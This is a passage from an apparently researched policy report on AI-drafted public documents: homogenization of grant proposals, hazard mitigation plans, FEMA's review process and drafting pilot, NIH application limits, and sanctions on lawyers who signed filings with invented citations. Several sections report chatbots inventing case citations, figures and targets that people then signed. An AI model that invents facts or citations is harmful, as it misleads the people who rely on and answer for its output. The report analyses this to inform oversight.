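Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, unrealistically, each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a plan covers floods and one for how much it covers wildfires. Plans at (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so the distance between them is 0.04. A plan that covers only floods, at (5, 0), is 0.4 away from the plan at (3, 4).

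A document's *distinctiveness* is its average distance from a set of recent documents, such as everything a funder paid for last year. Raw distances are hard to interpret, so researchers can convert them to percentiles. A proposal at the 60th percentile is farther from recent work, on average, than 60% of the proposals from its year. Percentiles can't show whether the whole group has converged, because if every proposal moved closer to last year's grants by the same amount, their percentiles would stay the same.

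The length of a text can also distort these measures. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With one embedding model, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, although the authors and topics were the same. This increase was eight times as large as a shift that Liu had earlier reported as a sign that conservative discussion was growing more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu controlled for length, the difference Liu had found between conservatives and liberals disappeared.

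The best natural experiment on AI drafting comes from the petition site Change.org, which in 2023 gave writers in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool 11 weeks before writers in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared trends in the two groups and estimated that access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to about 0.296. Access also made the median petition 49% longer, and Liu and Shu list the study among those where length may have distorted the result. Only a new analysis of the petitions could show how much of the 23% increase would remain after accounting for length.

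The general effect is probably still real. Liu and Shu also reanalyzed a randomized experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some people saw an AI-generated idea before writing a short story. Those people's stories were more alike than the stories of people who wrote without AI, and this held with all three embedding models Liu and Shu tried.

### Shared wording and shared content

Official documents have long repeated stock phrases. In *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025), researchers grouped similar Greek government decisions and found boilerplate at the center of the vast majority of groups. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes how template text makes bills look alike even when their policies are unrelated. This repetition may do no harm, as when two towns save a lawyer's time by using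 the same definition of "structure" in their ordinances.

Wording is easier to separate from content in software than in prose. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, where contestants compete to solve the same data problem. One measure of similarity compared the programs' text, and the other used embeddings designed to capture what a program does and how. After ChatGPT came out, the text grew more alike, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar the contestants' approaches were. Variable names and data-loading routines converged, while the choice of machine-learning method did not.

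The clearest example is the random seed, a number that programmers can choose almost arbitrarily. Many already chose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once.

Burtch's explanation is that people make some choices themselves and leave others to the model. Contestants tell it which method to use, so methods stay varied, but few specify a seed, so the model picks it. The study's data did not include the prompts, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the pattern well. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes a similar result from Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that the wording became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

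That may be less reassuring for a small town, because a Kaggle contestant knows the subject and wants to beat the others, while a clerk who asks for "a hazard mitigation plan for our town" leaves the model to determine which hazards to discuss and which actions to propose. If Burtch is right, the plans of low-capacity towns should converge in content as well as wording, because these towns leave more of the content to the model. Using different companies' chatbots may not prevent this, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which writing converged across models from different developers.

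### Grant proposals

The largest test of whether AI-assisted applications resemble each other in content comes from American science funding. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined abstracts of proposals and awards at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with start dates from 2021 to 2025. They used four datasets:

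| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones | about 1,600 | about 4,100 |
| All public awards | about 57,000 | about 74,000 |

The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and recorded how the vocabulary changed. They then estimated what share of the sentences in each later abstract an AI model had probably modified. Among grants starting in 2023 or later, the estimated share was near zero for many abstracts and around 10–15% for another large group.

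They expressed distinctiveness as a percentile, comparing each abstract with everything the same agency had funded the year before, and fitted this equation:

distinctiveness = βα + δ log(funding) + year + field + investigator + error

The investigator term gives each researcher a personal baseline, so β mostly reflects how a researcher's more AI-heavy proposals differ from the same person's other proposals, rather than how AI users differ from everyone else. The other terms adjust for grant size, field and year.

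Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more AI involvement were less distinctive in all four datasets. At NSF, an award at the 75th percentile of AI involvement was about 5 percentile points less distinctive than one at the 25th. At NIH, the difference was about 4 points. AI-heavy proposals were no farther from the investigator's earlier work than other proposals were, so researchers seem to have stayed with their usual topics while moving closer to what the agency already funded.

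The same increase in AI involvement was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of winning NIH funding, but Qian and colleagues found no statistically significant association with success at NSF. An NIH applicant may therefore have good reason to write a more typical proposal, even if this leaves the agency with a narrower choice of projects. AI-heavy NIH awards also led to about 5% more publications, but with no detectable increase in highly cited ones.

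Some of the convergence is probably in what the researchers proposed, because rewording alone doesn't seem to explain it, at least with GPT-3.5. Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts with versions that model had rewritten. It had reduced each abstract to bullet points and expanded them again, which changed much of the wording but was meant to keep the ideas. The average distance from earlier grants hardly changed.

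The study can't show that AI caused this. A researcher may write an adventurous proposal by hand and use a chatbot for a routine one, and comparing proposals by the same researcher would not remove that difference. The result also depends partly on the method of detecting AI. When Qian and colleagues based their estimate on Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suspect this is because most researchers used ChatGPT early in the period.

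The funding result comes only from the two universities. More importantly for small governments, the applicants were experts proposing work in their own fields, and most could presumably tell when a draft differed from what they meant. A charity with no grant writer may let the model choose more of the project, which would probably make its applications more typical than these researchers'. No comparable study of charities or towns has confirmed this.

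*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers more funders with a simpler measure, the frequency of 68 words and short phrases that language models overuse. It examines 221,425 abstracts of funded grants from late 2017 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the rate of these terms per 100,000 words rose by 51.9% at NSF, 27.3% at NIH and 53.6% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British funder. This shows that AI-typical vocabulary spread, but it doesn't measure how alike the grants are, because two abstracts can use the same terms and propose unrelated experiments.

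Naser also found that the average length of abstracts barely changed, so length is less likely to have produced Qian and colleagues' result. AI-heavy abstracts could still have differed in length from the rest.

In the latest quarters of 2026, the rate at NSF and the British funder was well below its 2024–2025 peak, while at NIH it was still climbing. The fall could mean that researchers are using AI less, that newer models use fewer of the telltale words, or that researchers are removing them. A funder that counts these words could conclude that applications have become more individual when only their vocabulary has changed.

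### Hazard plans before chatbots

Plans for different places were often alike even before AI wrote any of them. Frazier, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities and constraints to hazard mitigation planning*, warned that copy-and-paste plans and plans by outside consultants may not reflect local hazards. They scored the plans of eight counties in western Washington State out of 293 points, based on FEMA's requirements and further elements drawn from research and interviews with officials.

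| Who wrote the plan | Urban counties | Rural counties |
|---|---|---|
| The county | 51% (two plans) | 40% (one plan) |
| The county and outsiders | 41% (two plans) | 34% (two plans) |
| A consultant | none | 32% (one plan) |

Counties that wrote their own plans did better, but eight plans are too few to separate the effect of who wrote them from the effect of the county's budget and staff. *Mitigating natural hazards* (Feinberg and Ryan, 2022), a later study, also found that the quality of Washington's county plans varied with who wrote them. Frazier and colleagues add that rural communities tend to lack the expertise either to write their own plans or to evaluate a consultant's. These communities now have the same problem evaluating plans written by AI.

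Local plans from Louisiana provide more direct evidence of likeness. *Strategic hazard mitigation planning* (Gall, Li and Friedland, 2024) examined 64 of them, containing 7,729 proposed actions. Coastal and inland parishes (Louisiana's counties) face different risks, but their plans were not distinctly different. Most of the actions were building and infrastructure projects, and the plans were largely lists of aspirations without a real strategy for reducing risk.

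Parish plans may resemble each other because many parishes share a drafter. A disaster management institute at Louisiana State University supports planning in 60 of the state's 64 parishes, according to LSU SDMI's *Hazard Mitigation*. Four people helped prepare both the *Assumption Parish Multi-Jurisdictional Hazard Mitigation Plan Update* (Mitchell, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) and the *2025 Ascension Parish Multi-Jurisdictional Hazard Mitigation Plan Update* (Mitchell, Morgan and colleagues, 2025). Every parish also has to satisfy the same FEMA requirements, which probably adds to the likeness. Some of the likeness may be justified, because flooding is a problem across much of the state.

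Nobody appears to have compared AI-written plans with this baseline. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 measurement of how similar AI-written municipal plans are to each other, and such a measurement would be hard to produce while few towns record which plans a model wrote.

### Likeness and local fit

The closest measurement comes from *What Do City Codes Say About Climate Risk?* (Salazar-Miranda, 2026), which used a language model to classify 3.6 million sentences from the municipal codes of 204 American cities with at least 100,000 people each. Most of the sentences about natural hazards predate chatbots, since half of those with a known date come from sections that cities last amended in 2020 or earlier.

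Only 4% of the hazard sentences appeared verbatim in five or more cities, yet the codes had similar priorities. River flooding took up 61% of the average city's hazard text but accounted for only 9% of its risk, according to a federal index. Heat waves, hail and tornadoes each made up 8–9% of the risk and 1% or less of the text. The National Flood Insurance Program probably explains much of this, because participating cities must adopt minimum floodplain rules, and no comparable federal program exists for other hazards.

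To measure how well a code fits its city, Salazar-Miranda added up the absolute differences between each hazard's share of the text and its share of the risk, then halved the total. If a city wrote 90% of its hazard text about floods and 10% about wildfires, but the risks were 40% and 60%, the gap would be 0.5, so half of the text would have to change subject to match the risks. The median city had a gap of 0.70.

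Cities shouldn't necessarily aim for a gap of zero, because zoning can do more about floods than about hail, and Salazar-Miranda cannot say whether cities with large gaps are less safe. But the study does show that documents with few sentences in common can neglect the same hazards. A plagiarism checker would pass nearly all of this text, just as it would pass 50 AI-written flood plans that recommended the same drainage study and public awareness campaign in different words.

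Two towns on the same river should have similar flood plans, and a plan that resembles no other may be unusual because it is wrong. A council would therefore learn more from measuring how well a plan fits its town than from measuring how closely it resembles other plans.

### When borrowing helps

Copying from a good source can improve a plan. In *What factors predict the quality of hazard mitigation plans in Washington State?* (2021), Feinberg combined a survey of people involved in county planning with quality scores for 33 county plans. Borrowing between counties, the spread of ideas from the state, and a county's economic capacity significantly predicted plan quality, but the severity of past disasters did not. Feinberg suggests that more exchange between counties could help spread useful knowledge. The study is correlational, and well-run counties may be better at finding good ideas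 to borrow.

Feinberg's survey asked planners which strategies they had adopted from other counties, such as setbacks, wetland restoration or limits on building in floodplains. A planner who borrows one of these has at least picked it from a list of options. *Policy Diffusion in U.S. Hazard Mitigation Planning* found that U.S. counties also tend to copy their neighbors. Neighbors often share a river or the same kind of forest. A plan that a chatbot drafts from a short prompt may resemble plans from anywhere, including places with quite different risks. Spell chose the source of Kingsland's data center rules, but a clerk who gives a chatbot no source may never learn whose ideas the draft contains.

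A standard draft could still improve the weakest plans. Lewis County's plan, which scored lowest in Frazier and colleagues' study, earned 59% of the points for elements that FEMA required and 27% overall. A model that works through the requirements one by one could probably fill many of those gaps. The county would have a more complete plan and perhaps a better chance of federal money, even if the plan read much like its neighbors'. A well-staffed county has more to lose, because it might replace a plan based on its own knowledge with a more typical one.

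### The same omission in 100 towns

Shared drafts also change how failures are distributed. Suppose 100 towns each adopt an emergency plan with a 2% chance of omitting backup power for the water plant. On average, two towns will have the omission, whether they write their plans separately or all adopt the same draft. But the possible outcomes are very different:

| | Separate drafts | One shared draft |
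|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns with the omission | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no town has it | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that more than five towns have it | 1.5% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 have it | practically zero | 2% |

When towns use separate drafts, a few in a region will usually have the fault, and the others can lend them generators when a storm cuts the power. With a shared draft, there is a 98% chance that no town has the fault, but if one does, they all do, and no town will have a spare generator to lend when a storm hits the whole region. Burtch describes the wider problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which people who rely on the same algorithm make correlated errors. Sharing a draft may also raise the average loss, even if the average number of faults is the same, because the hundredth town without water is harder to help than the second.

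The advantage of a shared draft is that one correction can repair every plan. If an engineer notices that backup power is missing, whoever maintains the draft can add it and alert all 100 towns. If the towns wrote separate plans, someone would have to check every plan to find the two with the fault.

Checking a shared draft is also much cheaper. In the earlier example, a specialist would spend six hours on a draft with a 2% risk of a $50,000 error and reduce the risk to 0.6%. If all 100 towns paid for this separately, they would need about 600 hours. If they shared a draft, an omission would cost them $5 million in total, which would justify 29 hours of review. By the same formula, that review would reduce the risk to 0.006% for about a twentieth of the price, provided that the specialist could keep finding faults at the assumed rate.

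AI-written plans can have the risks of a shared draft without this advantage. The 100 towns may get plans that all omit backup power but are worded differently, so searching for a sentence from one plan won't find the others. The Louisiana institute knows which parishes it works with and tracks the progress of their plans, but an engineer who finds a fault in one chatbot-written plan has no list of other towns to warn. The developer could improve the model so that new drafts include backup power, but the old plans would still lack it until each council amended its own.

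## When the funder or regulator is the only real check

An *outside checker* is a funder, regulator, auditor or higher government that reviews another body's document, usually after that body has signed it. If nobody in a town can test its plan, the outside checker may be the first reader able to find a serious fault. For example, an official who reads emergency plans from 100 towns may notice that none of them mentions backup power for the water plant.

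Hazard mitigation plans are a good test of how much protection review by a funder or regulator gives. FEMA publishes the rules its reviewers follow, and it has also tried out an AI tool for writing the plans it reviews.

### How FEMA approves a plan

Under FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* (2022), a plan goes through two reviews. The state's hazard mitigation officer reads it first and can ask for changes. When the state forwards the plan to FEMA, it confirms that the plan meets all federal requirements. A FEMA regional office then formally reviews and approves the plan, except in states that have taken over this power. The town has to update the plan and get it approved again every five years to stay eligible for project grants. Two of the programs that require an approved plan allocated over $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient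 Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*.

The town's council must also adopt the plan, but it can wait until FEMA has found the plan "approvable pending adoption." The council then votes on a plan that has already passed state and FEMA review. Its members may assume that FEMA checked the local facts, while FEMA's reviewers assume that the town did.

Reviewers work from a checklist. FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* (2023) instructs them to note where the plan addresses each requirement, mark the requirement "met" or "not met," and explain what the town must revise. This process establishes that the plan covers the required subjects, but not that what it says about them is true.

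One planner in Riley and colleagues' four-state focus groups said the state and FEMA gave little feedback on what to improve, and called the process "more of a pass/fail plan review." This planner used the same template for several jurisdictions and found that different reviewers sent the plans back for different reasons. Participants also wanted reviewers to focus less on details that seemed trivial and more on what a town was trying to do.

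FEMA's forms do provide for more. An older version of the review tool, FEMA's *Plan Assessment*, requires the agency to write a narrative on the plan's quality and usefulness, with suggested improvements. If the participants are right, the problem is how reviewers use the forms, perhaps because they have too little time. One participant described the state agency as "stretched very thin." If AI drafting lets more towns submit plans, these state offices will have more plans to review with the same staff.

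### What a reviewer can see from a desk

The *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Side-by-Side Comparison* (2025), a guide from California's emergency office (Cal OES), sets out the federal requirements in detail. Most of them require the plan to describe, document or include something. For five of them, the table separates what a reviewer in a regional office could check from what requires local knowledge.

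| The plan must include | A distant reviewer could check | Someone local would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards that can affect the town, with a reason for omitting any commonly recognized one | Whether each hazard has a description or a reason | Whether the reason is true |
| Past hazard events, including state and federal disaster declarations since the last update | The declarations, against government records | Floods too small for a declaration |
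| The number and type of insured buildings that have flooded repeatedly | The count, against federal flood insurance records | Uninsured buildings that flood |
| Who took part, by agency and title | Whether the plan lists them | What they contributed |
| How the public could take part | Whether the plan describes an opportunity | Whether anyone came |

Some of these requirements are demanding. The rule on omitted hazards would catch a California plan that left out earthquakes, but not one that left out a particular culvert. A plan must also explain what a hazard would do to the town's buildings and roads, not just list them.

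But a language model is good at meeting requirements to describe things. If a plan calls a flood "highly likely," for example, it has to define the term in numbers, such as one event every year. A chatbot can supply that definition whether or not it fits the local creek. A reviewer who sees the definition can mark the requirement "met," but would need flood records to know whether the creek floods that often.

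The problem is clearest with public involvement. FEMA typically accepts a written account of the planning process without minutes or sign-in sheets, although it encourages towns to keep those in an appendix. Another planner in the focus groups said participation had been the hardest part to complete because it was hard to get residents and even the jurisdictions' representatives to meetings. A chatbot can write a convincing paragraph about public outreach in seconds, so this requirement is also one of the easiest to fake, although there is no evidence here that towns do so.

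A reviewer has even less information for judging whether a town can carry out its plan. The plan may describe the town's staff and budget, but a federal reviewer won't know that the town's only engineer is about to retire. When the town updates its plan five years later, the new version has to reflect its progress, but the federal rule sets no minimum. A town could list 40 AI-suggested actions, complete two, and still submit an acceptable update that explained this.

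### FEMA's drafting pilot

In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, released a plan for using AI with three pilot projects. Together they would cost about $5 million, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. In one of them, the Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC), local governments used generative AI to help draft hazard mitigation plans.

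FEMA wanted to reduce the burden of planning by speeding up parts of the drafting, which would give communities more time to involve the public and work out their mitigation strategy. This was a sensible division of work because a town has to make its own choices about strategy. The tool drew on public FEMA documents and existing hazard plans, and the agency planned to add demographic and environmental data so that each plan fit its community.

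FEMA chose its Regions II and VI for the pilot because their communities differed and were at different stages of planning. Region II covers New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Region VI consists of New Mexico and the four states in the focus group study, so the pilot included the states where Riley and colleagues had found planners short of staff and expertise.

The safeguards included online AI training, written guides to prompting, regular audits, privacy protections and data checks. FEMA also promised to keep a "human in the loop" to maintain accuracy, but did not specify in its description of the pilot whether this would be a federal employee or the town's own planner. The difference matters because a town planner who needed help writing the plan might not be able to check it.

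By October 2024 DHS had tested all three pilots. Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024) reports that DHS concluded from FEMA's pilot that teaching people about AI and getting feedback from communities is an important first step. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* took this to mean that FEMA's work was still preliminary. By then, immigration officers had given good reviews to a second pilot, which used AI to train them.

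DHS (2025) announced a playbook in January 2025 that offered state and local officials advice based on the pilots, with FEMA's as one of its case studies. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* lists seven takeaways. They advise agencies to:

- choose uses that serve their mission
- get support from senior leaders and follow rules for AI
- evaluate the technical tools they already have
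- address safety risks
- keep measuring results
- recruit people with the right skills
- ask everyone affected for feedback

This is reasonable advice for running an AI project, but a town deciding whether to trust a drafted plan needs facts such as how many errors the drafts contained, who found them and how many plans FEMA approved. PARC does not appear to have published any such results, and it is unclear whether the pilot is still running.

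The grants that made the plans valuable may also change. In May 2026 a review council proposed replacing FEMA's Hazard Mitigation Grant Program with a two-phase model, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). Local governments don't need FEMA to supply their AI tools anyway. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) identified 1,179 AI-enabled products for preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters, though many of them don't write plans.

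### Supplying the tool and approving the result

FEMA both helped planners and approved their plans long before it had an AI tool. Its policy makes it responsible for training and technical assistance as well as final approval, and Region VI has offered towns a planning template. A drafting tool goes further than this earlier help because FEMA's reviewers would be judging text written by FEMA's software.

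The agency has good reasons to do this. It knows its own requirements, so plans drafted with its tool should be returned for minor faults less often than plans drafted with a general chatbot. It could also keep a list of the towns that used the tool. If an engineer discovered that the drafts omitted backup power, FEMA could warn all of those towns, which nobody can do for plans written with private ChatGPT accounts.

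Approval may become less informative when a tool writes the plans. Suppose that half of all plans rest on sound local facts and half do not. Without the tool, 90% of the sound plans and 40% of the weak ones pass on the first try, so about 69% of the plans that pass are sound. If the tool writes every plan to fit the checklist, perhaps 98% of the sound plans and 95% of the weak ones pass. Then only 51% of the plans that pass are sound, and approval is almost no evidence of a plan's quality. These figures are invented, but they show that approval can become less informative even if the tool makes no plan worse, because weak plans no longer look different from sound ones.

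More towns would qualify for money under this arrangement. That may be good if the old checklist mainly excluded towns that were bad at paperwork, but FEMA could not use the higher approval rate as evidence that the towns had become better prepared.

FEMA's reviewers might also hesitate to reject text from their own agency's tool, and a town whose plan they rejected would have a fair complaint. Even a reviewer with no such worries could miss the same things as the tool if both relied on the same guide. A separate review team would help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if it looked beyond the guide, for instance by phoning the town's road foreman.

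### What a cheap application no longer proves

Some state officials now coach applicants in using AI. In February 2025, the Oregon Department of Emergency Management held a session for communities seeking FEMA mitigation grants. Its slides, *Using AI to Your Advantage* (2025), repeat a federal official's argument that AI can "level the playing field" for applicants who can't afford a grant writer or legal expert. They suggest using AI to compare a draft with successful applications and to find stronger language, and they warn applicants not to rely on it for accuracy.

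A funder reading such an application faces what economists call a signaling problem. An action that is easy for a capable applicant and hard for an incapable one can show the funder which applicants are capable, even if the action has no other value. Writing a grant application may once have worked this way, because an organization with a clear budget, good records and willing partners could write one fairly easily, while one without them would struggle.

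Suppose a foundation offers 20 grants of $50,000 each for a project that 100 charities could carry out and 300 could not. A convincing application would cost a capable charity $4,000 in staff time and any of the others $12,000. If only the capable charities apply, each has a 20% chance of winning, so applying is worth $10,000 on average. That is more than the $4,000 a capable charity would spend but less than the $12,000 the others would, so the others don't apply. The foundation could pick winners at random and still fund only capable charities.

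Now suppose a chatbot reduces the cost to $500 for everyone. All 400 charities apply, because even a 5% chance of winning is worth $2,500. The foundation has four times as many applications to read, and if it can't tell them apart, on average only five of the 20 grants go to charities that can do the work.

The example assumes that charities that write good applications also deliver projects well, which may be wrong. A well-run food bank with no grant writer might have found the old application as hard as a badly run one did. If the old application mostly favored charities that could pay a professional writer, it kept out capable charities too, and an easier application lets them compete. The earlier finding that places with more capacity win more federal grants fits both explanations, because funders may have been rewarding the ability to deliver or the ability to write.

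Better writing also can't fix every weakness in a small applicant's case. Participants in the four-state study complained that the thresholds in FEMA's benefit-cost analysis, which compares a project's cost with the damage it would prevent, were unrealistic. A culvert that protects 12 houses in a village prevents less damage than one that protects 500 in a city, however well the applicants write.

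Funders can look for evidence that is still hard to produce, such as completed projects, audited accounts, or a partner who will confirm on the phone that it has agreed to help. Much of this evidence favors organizations that have won grants before, so a funder that relies on it may lose capable newcomers who began applying when applications became easier to write.

### NIH's limit on applications

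NIH (2025), the main American funder of medical research, responded to AI-written applications with two rules for applications due on or after September 25, 2025. It will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed all or any section of it. It will also accept no more than six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for certain types such as conference grants.

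NIH acted because AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. But only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Neither figure shows how much the total number of applications has risen, or whether small institutions now win grants more often.

The limit is easy to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications, but it stops only the applicants who submit the most. If 10,000 investigators each went from two applications a year to four, NIH would receive 20,000 more a year without anyone breaking the rule. NIH also forbids its peer reviewers to use AI for their critiques, so they can't use it to keep up with the applicants.

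The rule against AI-developed applications is harder to apply. NIH uses detection software, but the notice sets no threshold for "substantially," and a detector can only estimate who wrote the words. The idea may have come from someone else, since a scientist can have a chatbot write up an original idea or write up a chatbot's idea by hand. The University of California, San Francisco, has its investigators certify their applications before the university submits them, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. This leaves the checking to the investigators. That is reasonable for scientists, who know their own field, but it would help less when a charity director signs an evaluation plan written by a chatbot.

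NIH's limit would also leave a gap if a foundation copied it. NIH receives repeated applications from the same scientist and can count them. A charity that sends one AI-written application to each of 40 foundations stays within every foundation's limit, because each foundation sees only one ordinary application.

### After the award

A grant won with an AI-drafted application can bind the recipient to promises it didn't know it had made. Suppose a charity's application promises 400 home visits a year, a number the chatbot generated to fit the budget, but the charity's only caseworker can make 150.

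The charity's best option is to tell the funder early and ask for a lower target. Many funders would rather adjust a project than lose it. But the charity has to notice the problem first, and a director who never examined the target may not do so until the first report is due.

If the recipient says nothing and fails, the funder can still impose penalties. When NIH detects AI-generated work after an award, it can refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. These powers come from the general federal rules on grants, which also apply to towns and charities that break the terms of an award. Refusing costs can do the most damage to a small body, because it may have to find money for salaries it has already paid. In hazard mitigation, federal regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile direct FEMA to review state programs at least every five years and allow it to recover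 money or deny future funds if commitments are not met.

In principle, penalties could replace some of the information that applications provided when they took more work to write. In the earlier example, a charity that expected to fail would gain nothing by applying if it had to repay the full $50,000. This works only if the charity knows that it would fail. A low-capacity charity that trusts the targets in its draft will apply anyway, and will face the penalty only after it has spent the money. Harsh penalties might also scare off cautious charities that could have done the work.

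### Compliance reports and the Delve allegations

For compliance documents, the outside checker is often a private auditor whom the firm pays. For example, a small software company may need a SOC 2 report before larger companies will buy from it. An independent auditor writes the report, which assesses the company's controls, such as who can see customers' data. Firms can also get a certificate that they meet ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Other companies sell software that automates much of the paperwork for both.

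In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused one of these vendors, a startup called Delve, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). The original post, deepdelver's *Delve*, also alleges that the company hosted public pages listing security measures that nobody had put in place. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarity of its reports to standard industry templates. These accounts don't establish that the accusations are true.

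Delve's explanation could account for the similar wording, because two firms can run the same test, pass it and receive identical paragraphs. The similarity therefore doesn't show whether an auditor ran the tests at each firm. To find out, someone would need to see records of the tests or repeat them.

The arrangement is risky even when everyone is honest. If a vendor prepares a firm's evidence and also brings in the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the vendor happy and may see little of the firm beyond what the vendor supplies. The firm's customers then treat the auditor's report as an independent check. IANS warns that companies that relied on certifications may bear the legal risk if those certifications turn out to be flawed.

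The owner of a small firm can test parts of such a report without being a security expert. If it includes a claim that the firm closes the accounts of employees who leave, the owner can ask someone to try logging in as the last person who left.

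## Who answers for a document nobody understood

If the former employee's login still works, the firm has given its customers a false assurance, and somebody has to answer for it. Answering for a document can mean three things:

- *Explanation* means giving the reasons for a decision and the facts behind it.
- *Bearing the consequences* means losing money, a job or a license if the document is wrong.
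- *Correction* means finding the fault and repairing it, along with any harm it has done.

A planner who worked out a flood elevation can usually explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. If the elevation came from a chatbot, the town still bears the consequences, because its approval counts whether or not anyone understood the text. But the person who signed can explain only how the town got the draft, not why the number is right. The council can still repeal the whole ordinance without understanding it, but to fix one clause, somebody has to know what is wrong with it.

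### What a signature certifies

Applicants for American federal grants typically certify that their statements are true, complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. That qualification protects people who make honest mistakes, but not those who avoid finding out. Under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, a claim is "knowingly" false if the person knew it was false, deliberately stayed ignorant or recklessly disregarded the truth. Violators can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that whistleblowers can sue local governments under this law. In 2023 it ruled that "knowingly" depends on what the defendant believed, not on what a reasonable person would have believed.

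Suppose a chatbot invents the number of families a charity helped last year, and the director signs the grant application. The director has probably not broken this law if they trusted the number, but may have if they suspected it was invented and it mattered to the funder's decision to pay. A target that the charity later misses, such as 400 home visits, is harder to call a false statement, though the funder can still enforce it as a term of the grant.

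Staff who have learned that chatbots invent facts will find it harder to claim later that they trusted a draft. A charity can't avoid this problem by skipping the training, because deliberate ignorance is treated as knowledge.

### Signing without reading: Aberdeen, Mississippi

Lawyers in American federal courts have a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, so good faith alone is no defense.

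In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer who sponsored the lead lawyer's admission to the case. Each lawyer's signature appeared on their side's filings. In late 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find six of the cases cited, four in the city's filings and two in Withers's. Its *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026, gives no sign that either side had noticed the other's invented cases, although each had a motive to look for them.

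| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| City's lead lawyer | Used an AI research tool without checking its output | $3,500 fine and a two-year ban from the district's cases |
| City's local lawyer | Let the lead lawyer add his signature to filings he had not read | $1,000 fine and removal from the case |
| Withers's lead lawyer | Drafted with an AI program without checking the citations | $2,500 fine, a two-year ban and a course on AI |
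| Withers's local lawyer | Discussed the drafts but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine and removal from the case |

Neither local lawyer had used AI or knew that the lead lawyer had. The court found them careless but not dishonest, and sanctioned them anyway because they were responsible for what they signed. It called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel." The city's lead lawyer worked at a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output, and the court treated her disregard of that policy as evidence of bad faith.

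The City of Aberdeen had not written the filings, but because of them the court canceled the trial, and the city lost both of its lawyers and had 60 days to find new ones.

The city's lead lawyer also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were invented. The court gave her no credit for this and quoted another judge, who had called the same defense a "stroke of pure luck." Governments and consultants argue similarly when they say that false references did not affect a report's findings. They may be right, but a person who signs a report is supposed to have grounds for its findings when signing it.

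*LLMs in Municipal Practice* (McKamie, 2026) describes another court that took the same view. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, a federal appeals court held that lawyers should not file any citation they have not personally read and verified. It ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each plus their opponents' appeal costs.

A town should be careful about applying this standard to its own clerk. Any lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists. Penalties may make a clerk read an engineering appendix more attentively, but the clerk will still lack the training to check it.

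Even attention may not improve as much as a judge would hope. Withers's lead lawyer apologized in court in January 2026. Two months later she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. The January hearing clearly hadn't been enough to prevent this, but the episode doesn't show that fines fail, because the Mississippi fines came after those filings.

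### The consultant's refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalize job seekers who don't meet their obligations. The final report cited works that don't exist, and the department learned of this from a journalist in August 2025. Letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) show how it got some of its money back.

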